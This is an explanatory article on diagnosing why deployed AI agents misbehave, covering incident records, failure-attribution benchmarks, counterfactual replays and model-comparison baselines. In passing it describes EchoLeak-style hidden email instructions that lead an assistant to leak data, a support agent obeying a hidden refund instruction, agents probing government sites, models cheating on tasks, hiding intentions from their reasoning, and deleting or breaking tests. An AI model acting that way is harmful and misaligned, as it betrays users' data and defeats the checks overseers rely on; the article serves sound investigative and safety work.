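# Diagnosing which capabilities a deployed AI agent lost or retained after an anomaly

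## Reading the incident record

After an AI agent misbehaves, the incident record helps an investigator decide which tests are worth running, much as a patient's history does for a clinician. The record consists of whatever survives of the agent's inputs, its outputs and the state of its tools. The investigator reads it to find out what happened, when it started and what else changed around that time. A good reading produces a short list of possible explanations to test, not a diagnosis.

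### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what such a record should hold, borrowing from accident investigation in aviation and other safety-critical fields. They sort causes into three groups. System factors belong to the agent as its makers built it: the training, the standing instructions (called the system prompt), and the harness, meaning the software that assembles the model's inputs and runs its tools. Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hostile text in it. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to grasp what it means, to choose well or to carry the choice out. The word "cognitive" here labels visible flaws in behaviour and assumes no human-like mind behind them. Each kind of record can reveal some of these causes and is silent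 on others:

| Record | Examples | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the activity log | System prompt, user prompts, outside content such as emails and web pages | System (from the system prompt), contextual (from the rest) |
| Outputs in the activity log | Written reasoning, responses, actions, timestamps | System, contextual and cognitive |
| Harness logs | Filters, parsing code | System |
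| System documentation | Change logs, training details, harness code | System |
| Settings and access | Model version, random seed, access to the model itself | All three, mainly by making a reconstruction possible |
| Tool information | Version, permissions, state, error messages | Contextual |

In the table, evidence of a cognitive error comes only from the model's reasoning and actions, the metadata around them, and the chance to run the same system again. The other records can still show that something other than the model caused the failure. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history but sometimes gives generic advice instead. The tool log shows that a rate limit blocked the lookup, though the agent seemed to have forgotten it. A coding agent that leaves a bug in place may seem unable to interpret error messages when its harness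 did not pass on all of them.

The case study is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters missed both the email and the outgoing data, but not whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be a failure of ability and the second a failure of disposition (what an agent chooses to do with its abilities intact), and a fix for one might not fix the other. To determine which occurred, investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning (the text it produces while working towards an action) and the change log for Copilot's defences.

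Developers also delete records after a set period. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep records for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs them, but this helps only if someone notices the anomaly before the records are deleted.

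### What outsiders can see

In 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tracked AI agents through the traces they left on the public internet. Two October entries in its *Incident Investigations* list the model and operator as unknown. One describes searches of historical newspapers across five archives. In the other, two workflows used public web services to analyse a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from the AI benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. One workflow split its code across 42 web addresses. The investigators could describe the task in detail but could say almost nothing about the agent.

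The same problem arose in a more serious case. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used public records from urlquery.net, which scans web addresses, and the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. They found crude, failed hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), agents sent the American site more than 200,000 requests on June 17. In the 40 seconds before the hacking attempt, some of those requests contained odd values where the site expects a state's ID. The researchers said the purpose was unclear without more context about the agents and their goals.

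Such requests might come from an agent that had misunderstood the site's numbering or from one looking for a weakness. The agent's instructions and written reasoning would help distinguish the two, but the requests alone are not enough. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled activity it had previously attributed to the company. This uncertainty affects diagnosis as well as blame, because an investigator who cannot identify the model has no unaffected copy to compare it with. Transluce informed the department on September 25, 100 days after the event. If the operator kept logs for only 30 days, they would have been deleted by then.

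### Finding the step that went wrong

Operators with complete logs may have too much text to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single evaluation in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens (word fragments). The point of failure may also be hard to spot. A conventional program usually throws an error where it breaks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result.

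In automated failure attribution, a language model called the judge reads the transcript of a failed run, a sequence of steps *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, and names the step *ê* that it judges decisive. The true decisive step *e* is the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which *ê* = *e*. Many of these systems consist of several agents passing work between them, so researchers also report agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the same agent acted at *ê* and *e*. A judge can name the right agent but the wrong step, and agent accuracy is useless for an incident with only one agent. *RecordRoute* (2026) also asks for the error mode, which is the closest of the three to what an operator wants to know.

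Research on the task grew out of Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs with human annotations. Its labels mark where a run failed but not the type of failure, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tries to add. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest scores. Five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. Claude Opus 5 was best at identifying the responsible agent, with 67% accuracy on the short runs and 82% on the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs. If so, the best step score on the long runs represents 11 correct answers,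 with a 95% interval of about 24% to 58%.

These results are well above chance but still too low to rely on. Specialised methods help somewhat. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached 46% accuracy on short runs and 29% on long ones, compared with 39% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best unaided model in the comparison. Some evidence also suggests that judge models encode more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on seven small open models. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt.

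Human annotators disagree about which step caused a failure, so a language-model judge that misses the official answer may have found another defensible one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* goes furthest, concluding that limitations in the benchmarks largely explain why language models had seemed to struggle. If so, the judges are better than their scores suggest, but an investigator still can't tell from the transcript which step caused a failure when several are equally plausible.

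*Who&When Pro* (2026), by Jiale Liu and colleagues, avoids the disagreement by creating failures deliberately. The builders take a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, inject one error and let the agent continue. They keep the run only if it then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. This gave them 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks. Each is labelled with the agent and step where the error was injected, and with one of 18 error modes, from perception and reasoning to coordination. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer, but each label is at least based on an error the builders injected.

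A high score on such a benchmark may not show that a method can diagnose failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked at 311 of these runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time. A simple classifier that scored each step on its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step, found it in all 311 runs. Recognizing these errors from what happened in the run requires comparing steps. In one run, for example, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step records that the book is not there. Since the classifier could not make such comparisons, the injected errors must be recognizable from their wording.

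Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels learned to rely on a different artefact, which is that the written reasoning in ALFAgent stops at the injected error. These judges scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled the later steps with ordinary task-related reasoning. Untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9 points.

Most incidents that an operator has to explain occur naturally, so the relevant figure is a tool's performance on natural failures. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both injected and natural errors. A word classifier found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures in the test set were injected and most of the natural failures did not involve coding or mathematics.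 Still, a tool that ranks first on a benchmark of injected errors could be nearly useless on a real log.

### Why a transcript label cannot establish a cause

Even with better judges, counting labels would only estimate how common an event is among failures. The operator needs to know how much less often the agent would fail if the event were removed and everything else stayed the same. An agent's context is all the text and images the model receives at one step, including its instructions and the record of its own actions. Suppose that most of an agent's failed runs contain a compaction, the point at which the harness replaces older context with a summary. Long tasks trigger compactions and are also harder, so compactions could be common in failed runs without causing the failures. They might be just as common in successful runs of the same length.

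*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues, against much of the field, that tracing a failure to something in the agent's history requires changing it and rerunning the agent. MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure modes based on 150 runs, includes verification failures but reports that these are also frequent in successful runs. AgentLocate, an attribution method, defines the decisive step causally, as the one whose correction flips the outcome. However, its judge estimates that step by reasoning over the log and never makes the correction, so it provides no causal evidence.

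Pakhomov and Nijkamp also give an example from their own analysis of ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, but the benchmark uses that channel in 225 of the 266 tasks they could label, or 84.6%. After adjustment for behaviour and attack method, the odds ratio between services and the remaining channel, local files, was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The 84.9% share reflected how the benchmark's builders had divided up the tasks. An operator's incident log can mislead in the same way. If 85% of an agent's work goes through the browser, about 85% of its failures will too, even if the browser is no more prone to failure than other channels.

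The labels in Who&When Pro are better than labels based on reading alone, because its builders changed the run and saw the outcome change. A judge reading one of those runs has only the record, like any other reader. To settle the cause of a real incident, investigators need to rerun it with one thing changed.

Reading transcripts is still useful, and Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) is a decent example of how to do it. GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model, had scored below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 11.4 percentage points in Transluce's own runs. Comparing transcripts suggested a reason that had little to do with skill. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of runs, against 29% for the older one, often during long processes such as training runs, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit.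 On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer model led by 7 points. This comparison is observational, and tasks without timeouts may differ in other ways, so a rerun with a longer limit would be stronger evidence. Still, the result made the time limit a more likely explanation than a lost ability.

### A case-report format for AI agents

Medicine has a standard format for writing up a history so that others can question it, and *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts that format to AI models. An M-CARE report has 13 sections: identification, presenting concern, clinical summary, observation context, model history, examination findings, diagnostic formulation, differential diagnosis, axis assessment, treatment considerations, the model's perspective, prognosis and follow-up plan. The order helps prevent a hasty diagnosis. Under presenting concern, the writer has to describe what someone noticed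 without explaining it, and under differential diagnosis, consider what else could have caused the same behaviour.

The assessment has four axes. The first is the model's default behaviour, which comes from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The second is its standing instructions, and the third is whether those instructions reinforce the default behaviour, oppose it or have no bearing on it. The fourth is the situation, which covers accumulated context and memory, hardware and sampling settings, and the nature of the task. Jeong illustrates why this matters with two models that both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions push it to answer however unsure it is. Retraining might help the first model, but the second needs new instructions.

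Jeong has written up 20 cases and grades the evidence for each:

- Level 1, self-report or anecdote: 8 cases
- Level 2, structured observation with partial controls: 11 cases
- Level 3, a controlled experiment that changes one variable: 1 case
- Level 4, a controlled experiment that an independent group has replicated: none

In the single Level 3 case, competitive instructions cut a Claude Haiku model's cooperation rate from 95% to 20%. The eight Level 1 cases all concern one agent, Hazel_OC. Jeong collected its reports about itself from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In one case, the agent reported that it received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, asked no clarifying questions and interpreted 54% correctly. Jeong attributes this to training that rewards the appearance of competence, based partly on the agent's own analysis.

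The largest of M-CARE's five categories covers seven conditions attributed to training from human feedback, and five of the seven rest on Hazel_OC's reports. That is a weak foundation for a classification that sorts conditions by mechanism, and Jeong fairly calls the classification a working hypothesis. The report format is more useful to an operator today. Its separate slots for what someone saw, how they came to see it and what else might explain it are worth copying, whether or not the named syndromes prove valid.

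### What weight the agent's own account deserves

M-CARE gives the model's account a separate section and rates self-report at Level 1. That seems about right for an explanation given after the event. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted deserves somewhat more weight, because it is part of the log and predates any questions about an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task in their reasoning before they cheated. They also caution that such text does not always match the process behind the action, and training can teach a model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

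Automated judges also rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao deleted that reasoning from the ALFAgent runs, the three untrained judges' scores fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. An automated attribution may therefore largely repeat the agent's own account, and an investigator should not count the two as independent evidence.

Later explanations can also be unreliable because the agent composes them from whatever its context still holds, which may be a summary or a false memory that it wrote itself. It can even be wrong about which model it is. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) followed a large group of agents running on Tencent's cloud in the autumn of 2026. Some identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but the investigators think they were probably mistaken.

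An agent's explanation of its own behavior is still worth collecting because it gives the investigator leads. If the agent says it followed an instruction in a certain file, the investigator can check the log to see whether it opened that file and what the file contained. If the log matches the explanation, the investigator has a hypothesis about instruction following that a rerun can test. If the log is complete and shows no such file, the explanation is false, and memory is one of the first capabilities to test.

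## Comparing the agent with its earlier self

A neuropsychologist usually meets a patient after the injury and has to estimate what the patient could do before it. The estimate may be based on population norms or on records of the patient's earlier life. Even a good estimate can show only that the patient has changed, so the clinician needs separate evidence that the injury caused the change, such as a comparison group or the timing of the decline.

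An agent's model is a set of numbers, so whoever holds them can make an exact copy. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a much better baseline is an identical copy that never went through the suspected history, run under the same conditions as the affected agent. Because the two differ only in their history, any reliable difference between them is an effect of that history.

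Suppose a coding agent starts deleting failing tests late in a long session. The operator could give the same task repeatedly to two copies, one with the session in its context and one without, and count how often each deletes a test. A single reply from each would prove little, because a model picks each word partly at random, so identical copies may act differently on the same input. Schulz and Scheuber also point out that the comparison can show that the session caused the deletions, but not which part of it did.

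An audit covered 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy. Only 11 fully met the standard for establishing a cause, which also requires determining whether an ability or a disposition changed and how long the change lasted. Another 25 met it in part. In most of these studies, the researchers chose the history themselves, which gave them an advantage over an operator, who starts from the anomaly and has to work out which history to remove.

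### Finding the layer that changed

The easiest test is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over, which removes the old context but keeps the weights. As long as nobody intervenes inside the model, its reply depends on the weights, the context and chance, so if the anomaly is absent across repeated runs, something in the old context was producing it. If the anomaly persists, Schulz and Scheuber call the change lasting and attribute it to the weights.

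This test requires more care with deployed agents, because a new session is rarely empty. The harness loads the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and often a memory file that the agent wrote in earlier sessions. Schulz and Scheuber treat a memory file as text that the model reads, so a true fresh start leaves it out. An operator who opens a new session without checking what it loads may reload the text that caused the problem and then blame the model.

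Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so it can't have lastingly changed a deployed agent. If an anomaly persists when the agent starts with nothing carried over from earlier sessions, someone may have replaced the model or altered the software that serves it. The model may also have always behaved this way without anyone noticing.

The next step is to restore the earlier version of one layer at a time and leave the others as they are:

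| Change made for the rerun | If the anomaly stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, no memory file | The old conversation or the memory file carried it | Suspect the model, system prompt, harness or tools |
| New conversation, memory file included | The old conversation carried it | Suspect the memory file, if the run without it was clean |
| Earlier model version | The new model plays a part | Suspect another layer |
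| Earlier system prompt | The new instructions play a part | Suspect another layer |
| Earlier harness build | The new harness plays a part | Suspect another layer |
| Recorded tool responses in place of live ones | A tool or the service behind it plays a part | Suspect another layer |
| All earlier versions together | At least one update plays a part | The behaviour is older than the updates, or something outside the operator's control has changed |

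This table is a proposal inferred from how agents work, and it still needs to be validated on incidents with known causes. "Stops" and "continues" refer to rates over repeated runs.

Benchmarks give some idea of how much the model and the harness each affect performance. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ran 12 models under the same harness, and pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a gap of 16.8 percentage points. Switching harnesses changed the pass rate by only 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. These results are weak grounds for suspecting the model first after an incident, because an operator is usually comparing two neighbouring versions of one model, which should differ much less than those 12 models. The comparison also covered only three to five harnesses per model, and the differences between harnesses would probably be larger if more were tested.

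Swapping the harness can also show whether the same model still fails under a different one. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared coding agents on 58 chains of requests, and between 67% and 90% of the chains got the same verdict when the harness changed. In 139 of the 264 pairs where a model failed under both harnesses, it first failed at the same request. Failures like these probably come from the model or the task. GLM-5.3-Flash was an exception, breaking protected tests at a rate of 26% under the reference harness and 36% to 62% under the others. *BOBA* calls this a property of the model, but a rate that varies so much with the harness could equally be a property of the model and harness together.

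Pairings complicate a procedure that changes one layer at a time, because a model's performance can depend on its harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with each of four harnesses on the same tasks. On 45 software repairs, MiniMax M3 scored 62.8 with the OpenCode harness and 30.6 with Codex CLI, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 32.2 and 36.1, respectively. MiniMax therefore ranked far ahead of DeepSeek with OpenCode but behind it with Codex CLI.

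Now suppose an operator updates the model and the harness in the same week, and the two new versions work badly together. Let *f*(*m*, *h*) be the failure rate with model *m* and harness *h*. The interaction is

*I* = *f*(new, new) − *f*(new, old) − *f*(old, new) + *f*(old, old).

If the effects of the two updates add, *I* is zero. Suppose the agent fails 60% of the time with both updates, 6% with only the new model, 7% with only the new harness and 5% with neither. Then *I* is 52 percentage points. Reverting either update would bring the failure rate nearly back to 5%, so the operator would blame whichever one they reverted first. Adding either update alone to the old versions would raise the failure rate by only one or two percentage points. Only testing all four combinations shows that the fault lies in how the two updates interact.

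A poor pairing can also make a capable model look impaired. On ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that span several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 with OpenCode and 59 with DeepAgents, but only 12 with either Codex CLI or Pi CLI, even though nearly all of its runs with those two ended normally. Zhang and colleagues found that in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, the model's reasoning included an intention to act but no action followed. Those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi CLI runs, so the missing actions can't explain most of the 58-point gap between Pi CLI and OpenCode.

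### Replaying the run with an edited history

If the agent recovers in a fresh conversation, the operator knows that something in its earlier context was responsible but still has to find out what. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose testing possible causes by restarting the run from a frozen state. At step *t*, a run has an environment *s*ₜ (such as files and databases), a process state *p*ₜ (including any random-number streams) and a history *h*ₜ that the agent can see. The investigator restores *s*ₜ and *p*ₜ, replaces *h*ₜ with an edited history *h*′ₜ and lets the same model continue. Other copies continue from the same point with the original history. If the two groups behave differently, the edit caused the difference.

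Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit. Take an agent that wrote "all tests passed" at step 12, which was false, and released broken code at step 40:

- Healed history: the investigator corrects the false entry. If the agent no longer releases the code, the error in its history mattered.
- Changed source: the entry keeps exactly the same words, but the record now attributes it to a user, a tool or another agent. If the behaviour changes, the agent treats its own statements differently from those of others.
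- Length-matched placebo: inert text with the same number of tokens and turns replaces the history. If the agent still fails, the length of the context may be enough to cause the failure.
- Injected error: the investigator adds the false entry to a run that never contained it. If the failure appears, the entry is enough to cause it in that run.

Other researchers have tried these edits separately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Jiayuan Liu and colleagues replaced nearly all of an 80-round record of a social dilemma with invented cooperative rounds. One model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models improved less. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues moved wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and messages from a user, tool or memory without changing their wording, and the rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. These results come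 from games and short reasoning problems, so the effects in an agent's working log could be quite different.

Editing the agent's history doesn't change its environment. If the agent deleted a file at step 12 and the investigator removes the deletion from the history, the file is still missing, so the agent is in a situation that could not have arisen. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to start before step 12 or repair the files as well. The state of the environment can greatly affect performance. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive bug fixes, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the repository from earlier stages.

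Pakhomov and Nijkamp have also designed, but not run, an experiment that would measure the effects of length, error content and source on the same tasks. If it showed that errors in the history cause the damage, the operator could edit the history, and if it showed that their source matters, the operator could change how the harness labels who said what. They estimate that the experiment could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points with 288 paired states, but only differences of about 20 points or more with 36 to 48. An operator with one incident to work from can expect to detect only large effects.

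The copies with an unedited history are essential, because a failure may not recur even when nothing changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore resamples the agent's decision at one step, using the same model and context, and lets the run continue. It repeats this to get a distribution of outcomes. If half of the unedited reruns succeed, one success after an edit doesn't show that the edit made the difference.

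Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still reliably changes the outcome. In one example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the confirmation changes nothing because the refund has already gone out. The decision was the agent's last chance to avoid the failure.

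Shah uses Shapley values for failures that require two errors together. These values average how much each step contributes across all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and the remaining step almost none. Shah has validated the method only on artificial runs with known causes, and it does not cover real tools with side effects.

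An investigator also has to decide how the tools should respond during the rerun. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay in a frozen environment. In a live rerun, a difference could come from the agent or from a service that now responds differently. A controlled replay avoids this problem, but besides the recorded responses it needs a rule for new requests, because an agent with an edited history may request something the original never did.

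### Checking that the replay matches the original

Replays of an agent's run can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a simulated tool environment. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, and the tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They restored a snapshot of each state five times, in processes that started from the same random seed. The five copies agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

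The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number stream. Each restored copy used the same seed and started the sequence from the beginning, whereas the live run had already used part of it by the time it reached the saved state. The copies therefore all met the same tool failures, which often differed from those in the original run. When the researchers also restored the stream's position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. An investigator should check a restored copy against the original run, because copies that agree with one another may share the same mistake.

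The final grade was the same in every condition because the script kept retrying each tool until it worked. A language model might react to an extra tool failure by changing its plan, but an experiment without a model can't measure how often that happens.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a similar problem in recordings of real agents. They replayed the code from 71 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised the number to 68. Most of the mismatches were small differences in printed text about when login tokens expired. When they compared only database changes and test results, the difference between the two replay methods shrank from 26 runs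 to four.

Whether such differences matter depends on what the investigator wants to do next, since a replay good enough to confirm a test result may not be good enough to continue from. An agent reads the printed text and might act differently when it changes, so the looser comparison is risky for a rerun with a live model. Even the strict comparison can miss a difference that affects later calls. In one run with 20 login calls, both kinds of replay passed every check, but one had used a single login token and the other had used 20. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first one. The request succeeded in the replay with 20 tokens and failed in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token.

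Hosted models add variation that the operator can't control. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original reply, while all 34 calls did on a system they ran themselves. Four calls is a very small sample, but Shah also notes that hosted models vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. With a hosted agent, operators can realistically aim to reproduce only how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

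### Prompt edits and readings of the model's internals

An investigator who can't restore a whole run can still edit a prompt and sample the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting a new set of responses for each, and a judge model assesses whether the results support a proposed explanation for the behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 does this work, an investigation costs about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

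In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a random-number function. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Despite its earlier errors, Gemma could follow the arithmetic once the names no longer suggested a range.

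Karvonen and colleagues then used these measured results to test three tools that read activations, the values a model computes as it processes text. Activation oracles answer questions about activations in ordinary language, natural-language autoencoders describe them in text, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labelled features. A predicting agent received a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some versions could also query one of the tools.

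None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the agent ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was similar with other predicting models, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings made no difference. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a connection between them. The causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

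This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a model's internals as a clinician reads a brain scan. A scan can show where the damage is, and the clinician can judge from earlier patients which abilities it is likely to affect. An activation reading might show that a model was representing concealment when it acted, but that doesn't establish that concealment led to the action. In a blog post on the results, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that, for now, causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

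A reading could still suggest which edit to try, but investigators may not need one for that. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which one of these tools had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. Both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Asking the affected model also seems to offer no special insight. Qwen3-8B, trained to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, did no better than a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen.

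CHIVE studied mostly simple behaviours in fairly short conversations, and each behaviour occurred in at least 30% of responses. An agent's anomaly may be much rarer. If it occurs in 1% of runs, 30 unedited reruns have a 74% chance of containing no example. Some questions also can't be tested with a clean edit, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was in an evaluation. Investigators most want to read the model's internals in those cases, and CHIVE's results don't establish how well the tools work there.

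A model's internals appear to be more informative when an investigator can compare them with those of an earlier copy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations before and after additional training, using text unrelated to that training, and calculated the difference. An agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The researchers warn that training on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, which mostly disappear when the training data also includes ordinary text. The effects of a commercial model update are probably much harder to identify this way.

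Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes another use for an earlier copy. The method takes the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens and exaggerates the difference:

amplified = after + *α*(after − before), with *α* > 0.

A small Llama model whose training data included 5% bad medical advice gave harmful replies to an unrelated prompt about 1 time in 10,000 without amplification. Amplification raised that to 1 in 30. This makes rare behaviour easier to find, but overstates how common it is in normal use. Both methods need access to the earlier and later models' internal values, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

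### When the baseline is missing

Many operators reach their model through a provider's endpoint, an address that accepts requests and returns replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint can look healthy while the provider changes the weights, numerical precision, routing or hardware. A copy that the operator believes to be identical may then be a different system. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. With such a fault, an operator could run the same agent twice and get one healthy reply and one degraded one.

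Operators can check for such changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-token prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. The probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

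The 2026 method needs only the replies. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the model can change which one is more likely. It was tried on 131 endpoints. Both checks require measurements from before the incident, so an operator has to start taking them while the agent is working normally. A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether the change was related to the anomaly.

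Sometimes the provider has retired the version that was running at the time. An operator can keep a copy of a model with open weights, but once a hosted model is retired, the operator has only old logs and earlier test results. The operator must then estimate what the agent could do before, much as a clinician estimates a patient's earlier abilities. The best baseline available would be a stored set of scores from normal operation, together with the exact prompts and settings.

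Repeating an agent's recorded actions on live services can be unsafe because many have lasting effects. An agent that placed an order during the incident might place it again. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during agent training, restores an agent's files and running programs but not external systems, which it prevents the agent from modifying. The investigator can replace the live service with a simulation, but the simulation may lack whatever set off the anomaly. When no good simulation exists, the investigator can give the model the recorded context from just before it acted and sample its next action many times without running any of them. This would show how often the agent makes the same choice, but not how the service would have responded.

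## What a dissociation shows and how to establish one

Once an operator has a baseline, they need to find out which ability has fallen below it. They can't tell from one low score, because most tasks draw on several abilities. An agent that fails to use a file name from an hour ago may have lost the name, or it may still have the name but have ignored the instruction to use it. Neuropsychologists address this problem by giving a patient two or more tasks and comparing the scores. If one score falls and another doesn't, the patient shows a dissociation.

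The main patterns are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that healthy copies of an agent score 95% on both a memory task and an instruction-following task:

| Pattern | Memory | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| No dissociation | 60% | 61% |
| Classical dissociation | 60% | 94% |
| Strong dissociation | 35% | 80% |
| Double dissociation, first agent | 60% | 94% |
| Double dissociation, second agent | 94% | 60% |

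In a classical dissociation, performance drops on one task but stays in the normal range on a second. In a strong dissociation, performance drops on both tasks, but much less on the second. Both are single dissociations because each describes one case. A double dissociation requires two cases with opposite patterns, such as two agents from different incidents.

### Why one dissociation proves little

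A single dissociation often occurs just because the failed task was harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones may have a single impaired reading system, which would fail on rare words first, rather than have lost a separate system for rare words. Shallice calls such a pattern a resource artefact.

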